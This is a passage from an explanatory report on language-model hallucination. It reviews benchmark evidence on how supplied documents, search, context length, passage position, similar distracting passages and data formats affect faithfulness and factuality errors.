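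The acceptable number of unnecessary clarifying questions depends on how harmful an error would be. *CLARA* (2026) answers questions about cancer genomics data, where the choice of denominator can change a figure such as the share of patients with a mutation. In a test with loosely worded queries, it caught every ambiguity that would have changed the result, but it also asked for clarification on 13 queries whose result did not depend on the interpretation. A machine-learning classifier was more accurate overall and asked far less often, but it missed one query where the interpretation mattered. If these rates were typical, *CLARA* would be the better choice whenever one undetected wrong figure does more harm than 13 unnecessary questions.

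## How far do errors fall when the facts are supplied?

Documents, search results and database records supply a model with facts, whereas a glossary only defines words. When the facts are supplied, the task changes from recall to reading. A model asked how much notice a tenant must give has to rely on what it learned in training, unless the tenancy agreement is in its context. In that case, it only has to find the right clause and report it correctly.

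Supplying text therefore removes the problem of missing facts, a major cause of factuality errors. It also makes faithfulness errors possible, because a model can only misreport text it has been given. Four things can go wrong when a model uses that text.

| What goes wrong | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the fact | It returns only the landlord's rules on pets | Factuality error, if the model answers from stored knowledge and gets it wrong |
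| The text is insufficient | The agreement refers to a schedule that is missing | Faithfulness error, because the model makes up a notice period; usually a factuality error too |
| The model ignores or misreads the text | The clause requires two months, and the model answers "one month" | Faithfulness error, and also a factuality error if the clause is right |
| The text is false | The landlord has since changed the terms | Factuality error in a faithful answer |

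### Web search in longer conversations

With web search, language models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right from stored knowledge. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% right, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 is also the stronger model, so search doesn't account for the whole gap. About 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves little room for improvement.

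Fan and colleagues built a harder test, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. For the first three subjects, a judge built on GPT-5-mini checks a sample of up to five claims per reply, fetching the cited sources in full where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the judge instead flags any reply that uses a nonexistent package, function or argument.

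The table shows the two models from late 2025 that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers (claims) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
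| Programming (replies) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rates are high partly because the test is designed to be hard. Half of the research questions are about papers that have been cited only 5 to 30 times, and requiring models to cite sources adds claims that can be wrong.

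In two cells the rate went up with search, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and 3.3 points for Claude on programming. Both increases are small enough that it is safer to conclude that search didn't help than that it raised the rate. Claude's increase is only slightly larger than its standard error, which would be 2.6 points even if all 600 programming replies in each condition were independent. GPT-5.2's rate on law without search was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so it varies by several points for no obvious reason.

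A separate experiment suggests that search is most useful for questions about real but little-known subjects. Researchers asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and used the same question templates for invented ones. Models hallucinated more about the real works and abstained more often on the invented ones. This fits an earlier section's account of how models check for unfamiliar names, in which half-familiar names are riskier than names the model has never seen.

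### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search reduced errors in references much more than errors in what models wrote about those references. The next table shows the share of claims about research papers that failed each check.

| Model | Wrong reference | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
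| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrongly said that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checks only whether the reference is real will miss this kind of error.

The failures occurred at least partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links their searches returned. They had found the right source but could not read enough of it to describe it in detail. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which they think explains the difference between the two models' rates. If so, Claude's rate was lower partly because it chose sources that were easier to read. A user who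 needs details from a particular paper will probably get better results by attaching the text than by relying on the model to find it.

A true claim also fails if the cited source doesn't contain it, so these percentages do not measure factuality errors. The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supports a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge is too imprecise to rank models a few points apart, but its mistakes are very unlikely to account for a drop from 83.9% to 29.5%.

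Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared in later ones. In the subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. It fell in programming, where conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left the model less to invent.

### Questions to a company database

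Much of a company's data sits in databases, and a model has to write a query to read it. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) tested GPT-4 on an insurance database with questions that ranged from simple reports to business metrics. GPT-4 answered 16% of the questions correctly when it queried the database directly and 54% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data.

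A knowledge graph stores facts as entities and the relations between them. This one consisted of an ontology, which defines the kinds of entity in the business and how they relate, and mappings from those definitions to the database's tables. The records were the same in both conditions and the graph added their meaning, so the result is as much evidence for the benefit of clear definitions as for that of supplying facts.

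A badly written query can return a real number that answers a different question, such as the count of all policies ever sold when the user wanted only those still active. Presenting that number as the answer is a faithfulness error, and the user can't detect it from the number alone. But a query can also fail outright, which misleads nobody. The remaining 84% and 46% are therefore shares of questions without a correct answer, and the hallucination rates may have been lower.

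GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may be better at working out what an obscure column contains, so the 38-point gap is best read as a historical result. Even with the graph, GPT-4 failed to answer nearly half the questions correctly.

### What counts as sufficient context

A model given documents may still answer wrongly, either because the documents are inadequate or because it misreads them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two causes by checking whether the text contained enough information to answer the question.

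They call a context *sufficient* if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. An answer is plausible if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, so it also works for questions from real users. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

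The definition is strict about missing links. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if the text also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would settle the question.

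Sufficiency has nothing to do with truth. A document with the wrong birthplace is sufficient for a question about the birthplace.

To apply the definition at scale, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a rater. Its prompt contained one worked example and told it to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, answer each from the text, and then give a verdict. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, the rater was right 93% of the time. A simpler check, whether the text contains the correct answer, was right 80.9% of the time, but it can only be used when that answer is already known.

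Insufficient context was common. The rater judged the text sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, which are about changing facts and were paired with web pages that people had picked by hand. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the share was only 44.6%, even though the passages come with the dataset. Raising the text limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference.

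### What models do when the text falls short

The clearest figures come from the 115 cases with human labels. The text was sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 79% |
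| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 78% |

All five models abstained at least half the time when the text was insufficient. When they did answer, four of the five were wrong more than 70% of the time (the last column, calculated from the others).

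The figures also show how much a better search could achieve. With s for the share of questions that have sufficient context, and w₁ and w₀ for the shares of wrong answers with and without it,

share wrong = s · w₁ + (1 − s) · w₀

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this gives 0.548 × 3.2% + 0.452 × 36.5%, or about 18%. For GPT-4o it gives about 14%. If a perfect search made every context sufficient, and each model then did as well on the previously insufficient cases as on the others, Claude's share would fall to about 3%, while GPT-4o's would barely change, at 13%. A developer using Claude should therefore work on the search, while one using GPT-4o should look at how the model uses the context. There were only 52 insufficient cases, so a single question changes the rate for that group by nearly two points. The models are also from 2024, so these figures will go out of date, but the method can still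 be applied to newer models.

### How documents can replace abstention

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. The 52% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy figures, which imply that Claude answered more than half the questions in each dataset correctly. The researchers suggest that any context, even if unhelpful, may make a model more confident.

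Documents are supposed to let a model answer more questions, so fewer abstentions are a problem only when they turn into wrong answers. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro made no errors without documents because it declined every question. With documents, it answered about 78% correctly, so it answered at most about 22% incorrectly. Most users would accept those errors in exchange for the correct answers, but a user who acts on every answer might not.

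Overall results can still improve, as they did for Mistral 7B, a small model. On Musique, supplying documents reduced its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8% of questions, while correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. We can't tell from these totals how many questions went from an abstention to an error, because others went from an error to a correct answer.

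A system that refused to answer whenever the rater found the context insufficient would lose many correct answers. Across the larger datasets, leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the text contained part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from stored knowledge. For example, one question was about an actress's role in a television series, and the text named the actresses in a film but not their television roles. Even a correct answer of this kind is a faithfulness error if the user wanted only what the documents support.

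The researchers therefore combined two signals, the rater's verdict on sufficiency and the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A simple statistical model uses them to estimate the risk of hallucination, and the system answers only if the risk is below a chosen limit. This raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to 10%, compared with using the language model's confidence alone. But the rater's verdict added nothing for Gemma on Musique, where overall accuracy was 18.4%.

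Training Mistral 7B to abstain made it abstain less often. The training set had 2,000 Musique questions, 400 of them with "I don't know" as the target answer. After training, the model abstained on about 2% of questions instead of 11.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. It made little difference whether the 400 questions were chosen at random or because their context was insufficient.

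### Telling a model what to do about gaps

A sentence in the prompt can do better than that training did. In September 2026, Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested 16 models on reading fields such as a price or an author from web pages. The pages came in pairs that differed in one row, so only one of each pair contained the answer. Both contained a decoy. For example, a page without a current price might still show "Was $493.00", and a page without an author might list a fact-checker.

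When the prompt included an instruction to return an empty value for anything not on the page and not to guess, models made up a value for 20.2% of the missing fields, compared with 70.7% without the instruction. The models differed widely. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 invented values out of 36 to 6, Gemini 3.8 Flash from 14 to 1, and Solar Pro 4 from 35 to 19.

Most advice about permission to abstain lacks a direct comparison like this one, and the effect is large. But the instruction both allowed an empty value and forbade guesses, and the test doesn't separate their effects. The published scores cover only pages where the field was missing, so it's unclear whether the instruction also made models omit values that were present. Every page contained a decoy, so the error rate on ordinary pages is probably lower.

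Most of these errors are failures of faithfulness in the narrow sense, because the old price is on the page and the model reports it as something else. Sometimes, though, the document doesn't contain what the user wants. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a metric that did not exist in a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence for it 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its score is not directly comparable. The models in Eliav's test with a fictional universe never invented a missing fact. How often current models invent missing information evidently depends a lot on the question and the instructions.

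### When the model overrides the text

Models can answer incorrectly even when the text they are given is sufficient, as the error rates of 3% to 25% in the table above show. When Joren and colleagues looked at such errors in the larger datasets, they found that models had sometimes failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the necessary arithmetic. In other cases the source contradicted the dataset's reference answer, so the grader marked a faithful answer as wrong. They could not find a cause for many of the errors.

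One possible cause is that a common association outweighs the prompt, as in the car wash question. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may pick Albert Einstein over Enrico Fermi even when the prompt describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity".

Their theory also implies that this effect has limits. It should not occur if training has left no strong association that competes with the prompt. If the two competing cues often appeared together in training, the model may have learned which one matters in which situation. The theory therefore predicts that models misreport supplied text mostly where it departs from what is usual. For example, a model should be more likely to misreport a two-month notice period than a one-month period if one month is the norm. A writer could mark such exceptions in the text ("two months, not the usual one"), although this is untested.

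The effect was small when the supplied facts directly addressed the question, as the scientists' profiles in TrapQA did. Most models did much worse on the everyday choices, where they had to make an inference to apply the deciding condition. The position of a fact in a long context can also matter, as the next section discusses.

### False and conflicting documents

A model that faithfully follows a document will repeat its errors. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly from memory, and the documents are right 95% of the time. Always following the documents reduces its factuality errors from 20% to 5%. If the questions are so easy that the model already gets 98% right, following the same documents raises its error rate from 2% to 5%. Supplying text therefore helps most with obscure, recent or private facts, and an unreliable text on a well-known subject can do harm.

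But models don't always follow the documents. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 4,900 problems whose context lacks the answer, contradicts itself or supports a false answer. In the last group, a model passes by giving that false answer. Even leading models of the time often failed to stay faithful to the context, and larger models were not reliably better.

Whether such a failure is a fault depends on which source should take precedence, so the prompt needs what Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy. For example, the instruction "If the documents contradict what you know, report both and say which is which" keeps the two kinds of error visible.

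The way a false passage is written also affects whether a model accepts it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues (2024) created passages that contradicted what a model had learned, either by swapping a name in a true passage or by having a language model write a new one. Models readily accepted false evidence when it was coherent and convincing. But when the context also contained evidence that agreed with their stored knowledge, they tended to favour that evidence. A well-written false document is therefore more likely to mislead a model when it appears alone than when it appears with a correct one, at least if the model has learned the truth. Stored knowledge gives no such protection for private or recent facts that the model hasn't learned.

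Under the definition of sufficient context, a text that contradicts itself without giving a way to decide which claim is right is insufficient, so the model should report the disagreement or abstain. A date, an author or a version number on each document can resolve the conflict by showing that one version replaced the other.

### What remains when the source is complete

Clinical notes are a good test of reading because the whole source fits into the context. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had models write notes from consultation transcripts. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from the notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The models also omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences that clinicians checked against the notes, although a smaller share of these omissions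 was major.

Both are faithfulness errors, though the second counts as one only under definitions that include omissions, as *HAD*'s does. No search was involved, so better retrieval could not have prevented any of these errors, but changes to the prompts and the workflow reduced the major ones.

At an error rate of 1.47% of sentences, 36% of notes with 30 sentences would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The true share would be lower if errors cluster in some notes, but a clinician would still have to read every note.

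Legal research is harder because the system has to find the relevant cases first. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answer from legal databases. The companies had advertised some of these tools as avoiding hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without such a database. The count included answers that cite a real case for a claim it does not support, a fault that also persisted with web search in *HalluHard*.

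Much of the difficulty is in determining whether a case is relevant. A search may return a decision that has the right words but comes from the wrong jurisdiction, so the text is insufficient to answer the user's question. It may also return a decision that a higher court has since overturned. That text was once correct but is now false, so even a perfect summary of it will mislead the user.

The law questions in *HalluHard* come mostly from the same study, so *HalluHard* partly updates that study's results with general-purpose models that search the open web. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 33.0% of its claims and GPT-5.2 in 35.6%. Although these rates are close to the worst of the older tools' rates, they are not comparable, because *HalluHard* counts claims that need a citation and the earlier study counts whole answers.

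## Does the arrangement of the supplied material matter?

A developer who gives a model the right facts still has to decide how to present them. The facts may appear alone or deep inside a long text, beside unrelated or very similar passages, and as sentences, a table or a list of fields. Most experiments on these choices measure accuracy, which counts an invented answer and an unnecessary "I don't know" as the same failure. They show when a model uses a text poorly, but often not whether it hallucinates as a result.

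### Length when the evidence is easy to find

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the relevant facts. They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge and inserted filler between the necessary information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2 percentage points.

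The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. They then masked the filler, which hides it from the model's attention but leaves the evidence and the question just as far apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on the multiple-choice problems and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming. Accuracy still fell when the evidence was placed right before the question. With 30,000 spaces in front of both, Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17.

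In one example, a model had to calculate x3 from three statements: x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly stated that x2 equals 100, then replied that it couldn't calculate x3 because the value of x2 was missing. An accuracy score records this only as a failure, but under the classification by Huang and colleagues it is a logical inconsistency and therefore a faithfulness error.

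Larger commercial models of the time were less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice problems and 7 on mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude appears to have lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems, but the paper prints identical Claude figures for two unrelated tasks, so they may contain a copying error.

### Whether masking is a fair test

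In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) objects that masking does not isolate length, because it creates long gaps between positions, which models never encounter in training. In Liu's main test, the context contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model must complete the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to 48% to 54%.

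Blank spaces can also lower accuracy, although Du and colleagues chose them as the least distracting filler. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces.

The objection weakens two of their three experiments, but it doesn't explain why accuracy also fell with ordinary essays. The kind of task may explain more, since Liu's model only had to copy a number, while most of the problems used by Du and colleagues required some working out. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found a similar difference. Irrelevant text clearly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but had little effect on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a single passage.

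An earlier result from Chen and colleagues fits less well with these findings. They added padding to each item in a long list, and models' totals hardly got worse, although the task required many judgements. However, the padding was a few repeated sentences about grass, sky and sun, labelled as irrelevant context, and real documents rarely mark the parts that a reader can skip.

A test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) suggests that length alone matters less for newer models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 solved visual reasoning puzzles while other, unsolved puzzles were added to their prompts. As the prompts grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. But the shortest prompts were already very long, so the test doesn't show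 how much the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant information, and a new call then solves the problem from that extract alone. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about documents. The method loses whatever the extract leaves out, as does any decomposition that passes on only an extract.

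### Invented answers in longer collections

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured hallucination directly. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, generated collections of documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance and no model had to judge the responses. Some questions asked about things that appear nowhere in the collection or details that a document leaves out, so any specific answer to them is an invention. The table shows how often each of six models, out of the 35 tested, invented an answer to these questions at its best temperature setting.

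| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 invented answers at the same rate with 32,000 tokens of context, but at 200,000 tokens one invented answers to a tenth of the questions and the other to more than two thirds. A developer therefore can't use a test with short contexts to predict how a model will behave at the lengths it will handle in use.

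Length alone doesn't explain these increases, because the longer collections also contain more documents, and so more records that resemble the missing one. The models are also open-weight releases that newer ones have since outperformed. Greater length doesn't make every model invent more, and in Eliav's test with a fictional universe it led to more refusals instead.

### The beginning, the middle and the end

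In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answering questions from several documents used information at the beginning or end of the context better than information in the middle. The effect still exists, but depends heavily on the model and the surrounding text.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models grade-school mathematics problems inside long prompts. They put the problem at the end or in the middle and filled the rest with other problems and their solutions, unanswered problems, or ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy for four pairs of older and newer models from the same companies.

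| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 90% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
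| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

Three of the four newer models did about as well on a problem in the middle of the prompt as on one at the end when the surrounding problems were solved. All four scored at least 20 points lower in the middle when the surrounding problems were unanswered, even though that prompt was an eighth as long. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

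When the question was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models were therefore often solving the wrong problem. The experiment moved the question itself rather than a fact needed to answer it, and a model given dozens of unanswered questions may fail to identify which one the user means. When the filler was ordinary prose, position made almost no difference to three of the five older models at any length, which supports this explanation. However, the small Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 30 points in long prompts of this kind.

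At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end of the prompt brought all nine models to within 4 points of the accuracy they normally reach when the problem is placed there. At 64,000 tokens, it fully restored accuracy for two of the four older models the researchers checked and left the other two 10 and 12 points short. Putting the question after the documents, or repeating it there, takes almost no extra work.

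The evidence on the position of a *fact* is more mixed. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval, tested 18 models with a fact at eleven different positions and found no notable variation. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that models did worst in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs. But most did best there when they had to restore a missing sentence, apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectors. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the preference also shifts with length and task.

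*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the weak middle comes from the architecture of these models and exists before any training. That may be right, but the paper leaves open whether suitable training can overcome the weakness. The results for DeepSeek and Kimi among solved problems suggest that it can, at least for some tasks.

Carefully ordering retrieved passages probably isn't worth the effort. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that elaborate reordering methods did no better than random shuffling. For over 60% of queries, the ten highest-ranked passages included at least one that was highly distracting, and a favourable position increases the influence of a misleading passage as much as that of a useful one.

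### Why similar passages do more harm

Suppose a tenant asks a model about their notice period, and the context contains both their tenancy agreement and the one for the flat next door. The second agreement is a near miss, a passage that looks like it answers the question but doesn't. A near miss is riskier than unrelated text, such as a recipe or a weather report, for two reasons.

The first is competition for attention, because all passages share the same total weight. If the model gives the right passage a score s and each other passage a score sⱼ, the weight of the right passage is, in simplified form,

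weight = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^sⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other passages. Suppose the right passage scores 9, a near miss 8 and an unrelated passage 1 (invented scores), and the context contains 100 other passages.

| Near misses among the 100 other passages | Weight of the right passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% |
| 1 | 71.4% |
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 100 | 2.6% |

A hundred unrelated passages together receive about 3% of the attention, while a single near miss receives 26%. The first ten near misses cause four fifths of the total decline.

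Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derived this curve and looked for the same pattern in accuracy. They held context length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of near misses, which were Wikipedia passages returned by a search for the question but lacking the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% of near misses caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every near miss did equal harm. The pattern held for most combinations of model, dataset and length.

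Filtering out only some of the near misses therefore helps little. In the example above, replacing five of the ten near misses with unrelated text raises the weight of the right passage only from 21% to 35%. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two small models in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly right when given only the right passage, and 24.5% when also given 19 near misses. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less similar passages of the same length raised accuracy only to 30.5%. The four remaining near misses may account for much of the remaining loss, although length may also have played a part. For the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain in exact answers disappeared when the passages were longer.

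Gao and colleagues also report that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context. That fits the results of Du and colleagues better than Liu's and suggests that length matters for realistic questions, at least in the models they tested.

The second reason is that a near miss often contains something that could pass for the answer. A model asked for a notice period can copy one from a similar agreement, but not from a recipe. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several kinds of misleading passage, then measured how likely other models were to answer from each one instead of abstaining. Passages that only covered a related topic distracted least. Among the passages the model wrote, those that mentioned a wrong answer and described it as uncertain distracted most.

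For example, one question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". One passage in the context named the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and another mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the second passage covered other songs by the same singer instead, the model answered correctly. Listing common errors in a prompt to prevent them might therefore cause some of them.

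Amiraz and colleagues also tested pairs of passages on a larger scale. Llama 3.3 70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weakly distracting passage added and 75.2% with a strongly distracting one added. For the much smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 80.9%, 75.5% and 69.4%. Search tends to make the problem worse, because the irrelevant passages it ranked highest were also the most distracting on average. A second ranking step, which many systems use to improve the results, made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting.

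Liu's results look even more dramatic, but they concern contradictory sources, discussed in the previous section, rather than near misses. Statements about the codes of other things did little harm. When the context gave a second code for the river itself, accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 25% and 52% across the five models, and no reader could have told which code was right. It is still more useful to resolve contradictions before the text reaches the model than to trim harmless text.

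Models differ in how they fail. In one of Chroma's tests, the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the context also contained advice from a professor and a high school classmate. GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer. Both replies lower accuracy, but only the wrong answer is a hallucination, specifically a faithfulness error, because it attributes one person's advice to another.

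### Formats for structured data

Developers often supply data as JSON or YAML, which are common formats for labelled fields, or as Markdown, a simple notation for headings and tables. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, compared these three with TOON, a compact notation designed for language models. In 9,649 runs, 11 models used descriptions of a database to find the right tables and, in most of the runs, to write queries. A query counted as correct if its result overlapped at least 90% with the reference result.

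Accuracy depended far more on the model than on the format of the descriptions. When models searched the descriptions as files, accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. This difference was not statistically significant, though accuracy varied more by format for individual models. The three strongest models averaged 86.0%, while the open models averaged 64.6%.

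| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% |

Llama 4 Maverick scored 20 points higher with Markdown than with JSON, while GPT-5.2's scores differed by only 2. Most conditions were run only once per question, so small differences may be due to chance. McMillan also cites earlier studies in which format had a larger effect, including one where accuracy varied by up to 40%. A developer using a weaker model should test two or three formats. With a strong model, the choice can depend on cost and maintenance.

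A more compact file format doesn't necessarily reduce token use. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but models used 38% more tokens with them on average. Some models didn't recognise the notation and kept searching for patterns from more familiar formats. In the worst case, Claude Haiku needed 16 searches with TOON to answer a question that took 3 with YAML.

McMillan measured whether queries were correct, not whether models hallucinated. The similar accuracy across formats makes a large effect on hallucination unlikely for the strongest models, but one format could still lead to more wrong queries that return a plausible number instead of failing visibly. The study also did not compare plain prose or graphs.

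### The same record in three forms

The prescription from the medical note in the first section, with its purpose added, can serve as an example. As prose, it might read:

> The patient takes 100 mg of doxycycline twice a day for seven days to treat pneumonia.

As a table:

| Drug | Dose | Doses per day | Days | Treats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline | 100 mg | 2 | 7 | Pneumonia |

As labelled fields:

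```
drug: doxycycline
dose: 100 mg
doses_per_day: 2
days: 7
treats: pneumonia
```

All three contain the same facts, so changing one into another only changes the format. A bare row, "doxycycline, 100, 2, 7, pneumonia", doesn't show whether 2 means two tablets or two doses a day, or whether 100 means milligrams. Labels and units supply those facts, and a model without them has to guess. Without the word "treats" to relate the drug to the disease, a reader could mistake pneumonia for a side effect.

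A table and a list of labelled fields also differ in how far each value is from its label. In a table with a thousand rows, the heading "Dose" may be many thousands of tokens away from the last dose. A list of labelled fields repeats the label next to every value, which takes more tokens but means the model doesn't have to match values to a distant heading. This may reduce mix-ups between columns, but none of the experiments above tested it.

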